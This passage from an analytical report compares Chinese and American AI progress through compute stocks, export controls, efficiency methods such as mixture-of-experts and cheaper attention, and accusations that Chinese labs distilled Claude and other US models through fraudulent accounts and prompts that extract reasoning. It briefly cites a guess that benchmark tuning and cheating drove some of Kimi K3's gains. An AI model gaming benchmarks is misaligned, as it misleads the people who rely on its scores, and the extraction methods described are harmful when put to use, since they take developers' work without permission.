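| Rentals reach 2.8 million, smugglers get 4% | 14 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
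| Rentals reach 2.8 million, smugglers get 4%, legal buyers get 10% | 28 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The 2.8 million for rentals comes from a forecast for the end of 2027 in the South China Morning Post, which ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud") reported in October, before Washington began requiring licenses for such arrangements. Nvidia had also started to restrict the trade. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia set its partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business, and that black-market prices for a rack of B300s were $2.8 million.

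The second row looks closest to current policy, since rentals are under pressure, legal sales have stopped and smuggling continues. It implies a lag of 10 to 13 months, which is a large increase but might not count as a wide gap. Thirteen months may be the better guide, because the American stock in this projection only doubles each year. Leading labs could increase their compute faster than that by taking a larger share of the country's chips, but not indefinitely.

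Rhodium Group's projections are less dramatic. The group expects strict enforcement to double the ratio to 12 to 1 in 2027, which would add 3.3 months to a seven-month lag. Even its highest ratio for 2030, 17 to 1, would lengthen the lag to only about 12 months at twelvefold growth.

Labs also need time to turn chips into models. If that takes eight months, as it did at OpenAI's Abilene site, a cluster that opens at the end of 2028 would affect releases from about August 2029. Because a wide gap has to last for a year, one caused by these chips would be hard to confirm before 2030.

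### Does China only need enough for one run?

CSIS argues that a country needs only enough concentrated compute for one lab to train a frontier model, much as a nuclear power can deter a rival that has more warheads. It therefore considers national compute totals the wrong measure. In its view, China could already match training runs on 100,000 chips and might keep up as clusters grew to several hundred thousand.

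The numbers for 2026 support this argument. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on chips equal to about 250,000 H100s, roughly 9% of ChinaTalk's total for China and half to three-quarters of what Pilz and Khan estimate an average top-five Chinese developer has. One of those developers could in principle have repeated the run by setting aside most of its chips for a few months. If OpenAI had the average compute of a top American developer, Astra's cluster would have been only 5% to 7% of its total.

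But the threshold rises every year. Astra's successor is due to get about 400,000 chips, equal to 1 million H100s. This is two to three times the entire stock of an average leading Chinese developer, and more than a third of ChinaTalk's total for China. A run that used all of Hyperion in 2028 would need more compute than that total. China will have more chips by then, but under the stricter cases above, such a run would still take up a large part of the national supply. CSIS similarly expects a mix of legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips to work for a while and then "hit a wall" once a single model needs millions of them.

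A lab also needs chips to develop the model before the final run. If it uses three-quarters of its chips on that run, it has little left for experiments or for serving customers. The argument applies best to a follower that already knows which methods work, and it gives little reason to expect a Chinese lab to take the lead.

### Could China pool its chips?

If no single Chinese company has enough compute, the government could put several companies' chips into one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considers this possibility. It estimates that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI compute in 2024 and China had 15%, each divided among many companies. Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the paper's scenario, China puts 10% of the world's compute into a national project while the leading American company has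 15% to 20%. The American company then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, and the formula gives a lag of two to three months even without a Chinese efficiency advantage. The scenario itself has China three to six months behind through 2028.

Pooling appears to help even more with Pilz and Khan's figures. The top five Chinese developers together have 650,000 B300-equivalents, nearly half as much as one average American developer. Combining their compute would reduce *R* from about 10 to 2.1 and shorten the lag by almost eight months. With *E* at 2.35, the lag would disappear.

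In practice, China could not use all of those chips. Many of them serve customers, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Others are in rented data centres abroad, where Beijing can't seize them and Washington now requires licenses. The chips inside China are spread over many sites and come from several manufacturers, so they are hard to combine into one machine. Since 2022, China has had a program to link data centres, the National Unified Computing Power Network, which CSIS compares to an electricity grid. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaFLOP per second, equal to only 150,000 to 300,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Such a network is also better suited to distributing many small jobs than to training one very large model.

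A single national project would lose some of the competition that has kept China close. If Beijing had chosen a national champion after R1, it would probably have chosen DeepSeek, whose models have trailed the best Chinese ones since late January 2026.

The United States could respond by pooling its own compute, and it has far more. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's total for all of China, although Google rents some out and uses others for its own products. Pooling would also help China only once, because after that the project's compute could grow only as fast as China's chip supply. The lag would start to lengthen again if American compute grew faster.

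AI Futures Project expected China to begin pooling compute in 2026. There is little sign of this so far, since the best Chinese models of that year still came from separate, competing companies. But China's government would have a much stronger reason to try if it saw its labs falling a year behind, so pooling is one of the more plausible ways a widening gap could narrow again.

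## How far efficient methods replace compute

Chinese labs can also catch up by getting more out of the chips they already have. This is part of *E* in the lag formula, which would have to be a little over two to explain a seven-month lag at a tenfold compute ratio. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed accounts of their methods, so outsiders can judge how much compute those methods save and whether American labs could use them too.

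### Using a small part of a large model

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 instead uses a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Each of these layers also has a shared expert that processes every token.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has the numbers for a simple comparison. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. A dense model of the same total size would use all 671 billion on each of the 14.8 trillion tokens:

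6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A dense version of V3 would have needed 18 times as much compute. V3's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, so at the same speed the dense version would have occupied that cluster for about 2.7 years and cost about $97 million.

The comparison overstates V3's efficiency, because a dense model of that size would also be more capable. A fairer comparison is how much compute two designs need to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Moonshot tested this for Kimi K2 with designs that differed in sparsity, the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. Designs with sparsities of 8, 16 and 32 needed 1.69, 1.39 and 1.15 times as much compute as a design with a sparsity of 48 to reach the same loss, according to charles2530 (2025), in *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* ("Paper walkthrough: Kimi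 K2").

V3 has a sparsity of 32. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) describes how Moonshot raised this to 48 in K2 by using 384 experts while still activating eight per token. Moonshot measured a gain of about 15% from the change, which is useful but far less than 18-fold.

Sparse models still need enough memory to hold every expert. They also run more slowly if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers used to penalise the model for uneven routing, but the penalty could make the model less capable. DeepSeek instead raises or lowers each expert's score in the router slightly, and updates this adjustment after every training step.

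| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | Not available |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 |

K3 uses a smaller share of its experts than K2 (1.8% against 2.1%) but a larger share of its parameters, partly because its attention layers and two large shared experts run for every token.

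### Cheaper arithmetic

DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed but risks larger rounding errors. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so one unusually large number can cause the others that share its scale to be rounded very coarsely. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale. It also moved running totals into a more precise format at short intervals, because the H800 chip's own totals were off by up to nearly 2% in a preliminary test.

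DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. V3 kept a few sensitive parts, including attention and the router, at the higher precision, so the overall speedup was less than double.

V3's engineers also had to work around the H800's slow connections. Sending tokens to experts on other machines took about as long as the computation, so chips that did one and then the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that does nearly all of the communication during computation. This may have almost doubled each chip's useful output, but it mostly recovered performance lost to export controls, so a lab with better-connected chips would gain less from it.

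### Cheaper attention

Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. The model also has to store two sets of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which it uses to find the token, and a value, which holds the token's content.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values into one short list of numbers per token. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this cuts stored data by up to 93.3%, enough to fit about 15 times as many conversations in the same memory. But the method requires more arithmetic. In *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (2026), Chen, Choudhari and colleagues calculate that the form models use when writing an answer can take up to 3.4 times as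 many operations per token. That tradeoff works well on an H800, but less well on an H20, which has plenty of memory bandwidth but little arithmetic speed.

DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in V3.2. The method first picks out the earlier tokens most likely to matter, then runs the compute-intensive full comparison only on those. If a model selects 2,000 tokens from a text of 128,000, it avoids more than 98% of the full comparisons, though it still has to make a quick pass over all the tokens to choose them. Zhipu has also adopted the method.

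DeepSeek took the idea further in V4 by also compressing stored tokens. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) explains that this method keeps nearby text in detail and distant text in outline, and looks up particular passages when needed. DeepSeek designed V4 mainly to make texts of a million tokens practical to process.

Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention does not keep a growing list of past tokens at all. It has a memory of fixed size, which it updates with each new token:

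new memory = old memory − β × (value the memory returns for this key − correct value) × key

The model looks up the value its memory already holds for a key, then corrects only the error. β sets the strength of the correction. The model also learns a separate forgetting rate for each part of the memory.

Delta attention's fixed-size memory loses some detail, so K3 uses it in only 69 of its 93 layers. The other 24 use latent attention, which can still look up any earlier token. Moonshot tested this mixture in 2025 in an experimental model, Kimi Linear. At a million tokens, the model needed up to 75% less memory and wrote up to six times as fast, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Three-quarters of the model's layers store no more as the text gets longer, which accounts for the 75%. The saving is much smaller on short texts. Alibaba uses a similar mixture in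 Qwen3-Next.

These attention methods mostly make models cheaper to run. They also help training, especially reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which the model writes millions of long answers. But pretraining uses mostly shorter texts, so we can't infer much about the cost of pretraining from a sixfold gain in writing speed at a million tokens.

### Learning more from each operation

The optimiser is the algorithm that sets how much each parameter changes after each batch of text. Most labs used one called AdamW. Moonshot switched to a newer one, Muon, for K2, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Muon did substantially better than AdamW in earlier experiments with the same compute and model size. But Muon also tended to make training unstable, and a sudden jump in loss can force a lab to discard days of work. Moonshot added a step that limits some of the numbers inside attention, then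 trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any such jump.

K3's other main innovation, Attention Residuals, changes how layers share information. In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total that every later layer reads, so by layer 90 the contribution of layer 3 is hard to distinguish. With Attention Residuals, each layer learns how much weight to give each earlier output. Doing this for all 93 layers would require too much communication between chips, so K3 groups the layers into eight blocks and lets each layer draw on the combined outputs of earlier blocks.

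Moonshot trained two 48-billion-parameter models from scratch, one with Attention Residuals and one without. According to Raschka's *Attention Residuals*, the model with the new design did at least as well as the other on every reported benchmark. The block version of the design needed about 20% less compute to match the standard design, making training about 1.25 times as efficient.

Outside tests have been mixed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a Russian and English model, reports that the block version of Attention Residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and added about three points on a hard knowledge test. But *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that Attention Residuals did worse than the standard design at 8 billion parameters. That paper promotes a rival method, and its 8-billion-parameter models saw only about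 1.3 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Moonshot used. Its result suggests that the benefit depends on the size and details of the run, but doesn't refute Moonshot's result.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning recipe for R1 saves compute by comparing each attempt's score with the average for its group, whereas older methods trained a second large model to predict the score. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, the $294,000 spent on training R1 bought about 147,000 chip-hours, 5% of what V3 had used.

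Post-training no longer takes so little compute. Moonshot created 51.2 million temporary virtual computers to train and evaluate K3, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot trained nine specialist models, covering three kinds of work at three levels of effort, and then taught one model to imitate them all. DeepSeek had proposed this approach for V4 because training a model on many skills at once often improves some at the expense of others.

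### The 2.5-fold claim

In its Kimi K3 announcement, Moonshot claims "an approximate 2.5× improvement in overall scaling efficiency compared to Kimi K2", meaning that K2's recipe would need about 2.5 times as much compute to get the same result. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) shows how researchers calculate such figures. They train models of several sizes with each recipe, fit a curve of loss against compute for the old recipe, and use the curve to estimate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match the new recipe's loss.

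Only part of the factor of 2.5 can be traced to particular changes. Attention Residuals account for a factor of 1.25. K3 also has a sparsity of 56, up from K2's 48, and extrapolating from Moonshot's earlier measurements suggests this adds about 5%. Together these give about 1.3, which leaves a factor of 1.9 for everything else, including delta attention, a refined version of Muon, and better data and training recipes. This split is rough because such gains don't always multiply exactly. Data and training recipes probably matter a lot, but Moonshot has published much less about them than about the architecture. Without K2's and K3's training data, nobody outside the company can repeat the full comparison.

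The figure is plausible but not exceptional. Moonshot released K3 a year after K2, so its methods improved about 2.5-fold per year. The lag formula used an illustrative growth rate of threefold a year for everyone. If that is about right, Moonshot kept pace with the field but gained no ground through better methods alone.

### How much of K3 is size?

Efficiency is only part of the difference between K2 and K3, because K3 is also much bigger. According to Kimi's technical report, active parameters rose from 32.6 billion to 104.2 billion, so K3 does 3.2 times as much arithmetic for each token. When Moonshot announced the model, outsiders had guessed 50 billion active parameters, which made K3 look more efficient than it is.

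If Moonshot trained both models on the same number of tokens, K3 used 3.2 times as much physical compute as K2 and about eight times as much effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, model size accounts for 56% of the increase in effective compute and efficiency for 44%. If Moonshot trained K3 on more tokens than K2, efficiency's share is smaller.

The models' scores help convert this to months. K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, 11 points more than Kimi K2 Thinking. But K2.6, from the same trillion-parameter line as K2, had already gained five of those points, so at most about six came with the larger model and its new architecture. If size supplied 56% of the six, it added about three and a half points. Without them, K3 would have scored about 154, and China's lag would have stayed at seven months instead of falling to four and a half.

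Thezvi was therefore probably right that much of K3's gain came from its size. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, also supports this, since it scored within a point of K3 two weeks later.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a partial counterexample. It does less than half as much arithmetic per token as K3, and in April it was 8.5 months behind. By August, an updated version, presumably no bigger, scored 155.2, only two points below K3. Better post-training can evidently make up for a lot of size, at least on this index.

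Moonshot, one of China's most efficient labs, doesn't think efficiency is enough, and it used its efficiency gains to build a bigger model. Its K3 technical report argues that open models have improved quickly in reinforcement learning and reasoning but have mostly stayed near a trillion parameters. According to genaiassembling's summary of the argument, labs that apply increasingly similar post-training to models of similar size will get similar results, while the best closed models pull further ahead.

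K3's size made it expensive to serve. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips, and the company had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers because it was short of compute.

K3 still took little compute to train by American standards. If it was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Better methods have therefore greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability since 2023, but catching up with a leader whose methods are also improving is much harder.

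### Published methods help both sides

Suppose a Chinese lab with a tenth of an American lab's compute finds a method that makes training 2.5 times as efficient. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the lag formula implies that the Chinese lab's lag falls from 11.1 months to 6.7. If the American lab adopts the method for its next model, the lag returns to 11.1 months. A method narrows the gap permanently only if the leader can't use it, doesn't need it or continues to overlook it.

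Methods spread quickly among labs that publish their work. Moonshot's K3 uses DeepSeek's latent attention and an improved version of DeepSeek's load balancing. Moonshot published Attention Residuals in March 2026, and AliceAI's developers were using it by November. Moonshot had also described delta attention in 2025, so American labs could study both of K3's main architectural changes well before the model came out. The company has since released much of the software that makes them run fast.

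Chinese labs also use ideas from US research. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the attention-based design that these models build on. Kimi Delta Attention extends Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed.

It is harder to tell what the leading American labs have adopted, because they rarely describe their models. Epoch AI thinks most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, though American labs may have adopted it independently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers at American companies often mention Chinese open models in their papers, while American patents almost never do. So American companies are paying attention to Chinese work, but that doesn't prove that Claude or GPT uses any of it.

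The secrecy also makes the exchange unequal. OpenAI can read how Moonshot trained K3 but hasn't published how it trained GPT-6 Astra. American labs can add Chinese methods to their own, while Chinese labs have to rediscover or infer the unpublished American ones.

### Finding methods takes compute too

The experiments behind a new method are often cheap. Moonshot's two Attention Residuals models each had 3 billion active parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the pair took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.5% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. At V3's training speed, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have trained both in about 20 hours for roughly $80,000, which a well-funded Chinese start-up can easily afford.

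But a lab has to test many ideas to find one that works, and two hundred such tests would use three times as much compute as V3's pretraining. A lab with ten times the chips can test more ideas at once and on larger models. As Parrack's estimate suggests, however, research speeds up far less than proportionally with compute, since somebody still has to think of the ideas and interpret the results.

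Larger tests matter because some problems and benefits show up only at scale. Moonshot's announcement describes routing and optimisation as "first-order challenges" at K3's level of sparsity. A lab that can do only one or two large runs a year also has to be careful about what it changes. According to Chen and colleagues, a prominent Moonshot researcher said the team kept latent attention in K3 because it had not found anything better and did not want to change too much at once. Chen and colleagues consider latent attention poorly suited to agentic work, in which a model repeatedly reads long tool outputs, and expect Moonshot to replace it.

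### Does scarcity make labs more efficient?

One argument is that Chinese labs find better methods because they are short of chips. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that Chinese labs had made attention more efficient by "an order of magnitude", while American labs at first just used more compute. DualPipe is an example, since DeepSeek might not have developed it if it had owned chips with fast connections.

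Jin and colleagues searched AI papers posted from 2022 to 2025 for work on saving compute or memory and counted the contributions by authors in China and the United States. After the export controls of October 2022, China's output rose relative to America's in several areas of this work, including model compression and cheaper ways to run and adapt models.

This fits the scarcity argument but doesn't prove it, and Jin and colleagues present their results only as associations. The study compares numbers of papers, not shares of each country's research, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall. The controls also came a few weeks before ChatGPT, which changed what researchers everywhere were working on. Several of the fields measured, such as running small models on phones, have little to do with training frontier models.

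American labs also have strong reasons to save compute. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on chips gains far more from a 20% saving than Moonshot does, and no American lab has as many chips as it would like. Chinese labs may differ in that they can't put off work on efficiency, whereas an American lab under pressure to release a model can sometimes buy more compute instead.

### Are Chinese methods ahead?

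In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that Chinese labs needed about twice as much compute as the best foreign labs because their architectures and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. This fourfold difference would make the contribution of methods to *E* about a quarter.

Chinese labs have probably made up most of that fourfold deficit since. Kimi K2 Thinking used much less training compute than GPT-5 but trailed it by only five points. The gap should have been far larger if Moonshot's methods were still four times less efficient than OpenAI's. But OpenAI also got much more out of its compute than xAI did, so its methods were far ahead of at least one well-funded American rival's.

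Running costs don't reveal a large Chinese advantage either. K3 cost only 10% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference would probably have been much larger if Moonshot's methods were several times better than OpenAI's.

This evidence best fits rough parity between Chinese and American methods. Chinese labs may be ahead in some areas, such as handling very long texts efficiently, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough for anyone to be sure. If the two sides' methods are about equally good, they contribute a factor of about one to *E*. The rest of *E* would have to come from other things, such as a larger share of compute going to research, or what Chinese labs learn from American models.

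## What Chinese labs gain from following and distilling US models

Chinese labs seem to get a little over twice as much out of each chip as American labs do. If their methods are about equally good, part of the reason is probably that Chinese labs are following American ones. A follower knows that a goal is reachable, and it can read about methods that work, hire people who have used them, and train its own models on the leader's outputs. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one, gets most of the attention because American companies and officials call it theft.

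### Learning without copying

Just knowing that a method works is very valuable. Suppose a lab could spend $50 million on a new training method that would be worth $100 million if it succeeded. With a one-in-five chance of success, the expected return is $20 million, so the lab should not fund it. Once a rival releases a product that evidently uses such a method, the chance might rise to four in five, making the expected return $80 million, which is more than the method would cost.

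OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later using its own training method. DeepSeek may well have been working on reasoning already, but o1's scores were good evidence that the work justified the compute, and OpenAI can't sell a model without revealing how well it performs.

The leading American labs publish little about how their methods work, but anyone can study their products. Thezvi thinks Moonshot follows these labs partly by looking at what American models write and copying the techniques behind it.

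People carry knowledge that papers leave out. A new hire who remembers which experiments failed, for example, can save a lab from repeating them. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, did his doctorate in the United States, and ByteDance hired the longtime Google researcher Wu Yonghui in 2025 to lead work on its models. Some information is also stolen. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites a former Google engineer, convicted by a jury in January 2026, who took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working as chief technology officer of a start-up in China. It is hard to estimate how many months any of this saves Chinese labs.

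### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial.

In its fullest form, distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The student reads the same text, and training reduces this quantity at each position:

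loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%. The student then learns that Canberra is the right answer and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Toronto. It would learn only the right answer if it were trained on just the teacher's finished sentence.

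A lab can do this with its own models or with any open-weight model. It generally can't do it through a paid interface, because the leading American companies sell the model's text output. Some interfaces have offered probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but not for every token. scaling01 notes that, strictly speaking, real distillation needs access to the model itself.

To train a student model on a teacher model's written answers, a lab needs only the text. It collects the teacher's responses to many prompts, discards the bad ones and trains the student to predict the rest. This works very well for style, format and the usual approach to a task, but less well for knowledge, because the student can learn to sound like an expert without acquiring the expert's knowledge.

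Answers that come with their reasoning are more valuable, as DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, but 72.6%, with much less compute, after learning to imitate about 800,000 examples, most with R1's full reasoning.

But the student's pretraining still mattered. Trained on the same examples, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%. R1 scored 79.8%, so none of these students matched the teacher.

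DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning, but American companies usually hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so a lab that pays to use them gets less to work with. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. An explanation written afterwards may not match how the model reached its answer, but it can still be a useful example of how to solve the problem.

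The teacher model can also grade the student model's work. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a program can check a sum but not a legal memo. A stronger model can grade the memo against a list of criteria, and the lab needs only paid access to that model. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it may find approaches that the teacher wouldn't have used. But the scores are useful only if the student sometimes succeeds, and the lab needs its own chips to generate all the attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, and that distillers also use Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

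### The accusations and the replies

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that DeepSeek had very probably copied American models without permission. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek's employees extracted reasoning from its models, and that R1 had similar "reasoning structures and phrase patterns".

DeepSeek denied this during the peer review of its *Nature* paper, Scientific American reported. Its researchers said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to pretrain its base model would have included some AI-written text. R1-Zero lends the denial some support, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems was enough to teach it to reason at length.

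OpenAI repeated its charge in February 2026. According to written testimony by Mahmood, a witness before the same committee, OpenAI's memo accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. Anthropic published figures on February 23. It had found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies:

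| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic expressed high confidence in these attributions. In Moonshot's case, it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic competes with all three labs, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Google has also reported attempts to distill Gemini, including one that used more than 100,000 prompts, but not all of the attempts came from China.

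Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered an April 23 memo by Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported.

A week after Kimi K3's release in July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

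The most detailed government accusation is a joint advisory on distillation that the US NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued on September 8. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' work. China's foreign ministry called this "groundless" and credited the country's scientific self-reliance, Osmonbekov reports.

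The agencies name twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after R1. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the stated period. DeepSeek kept updating V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions. If so, most of the list is irrelevant to the original R1, whose release shook the stock market.

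The list for Moonshot includes one of Google's image models twice, once under its nickname. It also includes an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to build on. These slips don't show that the main charge is false, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

The agencies also wrote that Beijing probably knew about the distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and a weaker claim than saying the state directed the companies.

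### Traces in Kimi K3

Outsiders can look for signs of copying in a model's behavior. Several people did this informally in the days after K3's release, and thezvi collected their results. One user found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. The same user statistically compared the wording of many models' answers and found K3's suspiciously close to Claude's. Another noticed that K3's reasoning, like Claude's, tends to end with decisions about formatting.

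The AI safety researcher Jan Betley found that Claude gives a lower probability that the AI bubble will burst when the question is about investing in Anthropic, and that K3 does the same.

A model can pick up the name Claude from web pages that contain Claude's conversations, so the first result is weak evidence. A slight bias in favor of Anthropic is harder to explain that way. Together, these tests make it likely that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's text in some form. But they can't show how much K3 gained from it, because a model picks up verbal habits far more easily than the ability to do hard tasks.

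### How much distillation explains

thezvi's view is that distillation from Claude is clearly part of K3's story and "clearly nothing close to the whole story". He adds that Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little. That is an important point, because it means that proof of copying isn't proof of a large benefit.

By a rough calculation, copying is cheap. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total was 6.8 billion tokens. At $25 per million, about what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8's output, those tokens would cost $170,000. Long prompts would add to the bill, but any serious AI company could afford it.

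Those 6.8 billion tokens are only 0.04% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2, so they could hardly have made a difference in pretraining. They could have mattered a great deal in post-training, since Moonshot's exchanges number more than four times the 800,000 examples in one of R1's imitation rounds.

The agencies inferred from the "sheer scale" of the copying that it must be the core of Chinese AI development. The scale alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the copying involved billions of tokens and developers pretrain on trillions.

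The companies that copied most did not do best either. MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic found, but it has not held the Chinese record on the ECI at any point since R1's release. Alibaba and Zhipu have both held it, and neither was among the three companies that Anthropic named in February. The comparison is limited because it covers only the copying of Claude that Anthropic detected.

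Timing also limits what K3 could have learned from Fable 5, which came out 37 days before it. K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, so its pretraining was probably finished or nearly finished when Fable 5 appeared. Fable 5 could still have improved the last weeks of post-training. Moonshot could have started using it quickly, since Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer, and the agencies say it did.

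This fits the difference between K3's pretraining and post-training. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind US models, while the finished model is about five months behind on the ECI. If both figures are right, post-training narrowed the gap by about three months. thezvi attributes the smaller gap in post-training partly to distillation, but Moonshot's own reinforcement learning must also have contributed, and its choice of which benchmarks to target may have too.

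Gavin Leech, an AI researcher whom thezvi quotes, guesses that distillation from Claude accounts for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains, less than either tuning to benchmarks or cheating on them. In his breakdown, only 3 of those 15 points come from imitating Claude's text, and the other 12 come from using frontier models to grade synthetic data or pick the best answers. He therefore considers Claude more useful for evaluating training data than for writing it.

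ECI scores allow a rough conversion of such shares into months. K3 scored about six points more than Kimi K2.6. If distillation supplied 15% of that gain, K3 would have scored about 156.4 without it and still lagged by 4.4 months. If distillation supplied half, K3 would have scored a little over 154 without it and lagged by about seven months. These estimates exclude anything K2.6 had already gained from American models.

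Dean Ball thinks K3's performance can't be "explained away by distillation". His opinion counts for a bit more because it doesn't suit his employer, OpenAI, which is one of the companies complaining about the practice.

Some analysts credit efficiency instead. Brendan Burke of Futurum Group emphasises attention mechanisms that need less compute. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. Just Security, however, argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

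Both explanations can be right because they are mostly about different things. More efficient attention reduces the compute a model needs, while training on Claude's answers teaches it skills such as writing good code. But distillation also makes a lab look more efficient than it is. An American company uses compute to discover how to do a task, and a Chinese company benefits without counting that compute in its own total. In the lag formula, this raises *E* even if the two companies' methods are identical.

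scaling01 looked for the date when distillation began on a large scale by checking when Chinese progress sped up. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. That fits the agencies' claim that Moonshot's campaign began by mid-2025, but not their claim that DeepSeek's began in 2024. scaling01 doesn't consider it a good estimate, and lists other possible causes. Catching up may simply be easier than leading, and looking only at the fastest Chinese labs picks out those whose gambles paid off.

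### Are Chinese models weak where Claude refuses?

K3 may have done poorly on cybersecurity because it learned from Claude, which refuses many requests about hacking. If so, K3 should also be weak in other subjects Claude avoids.

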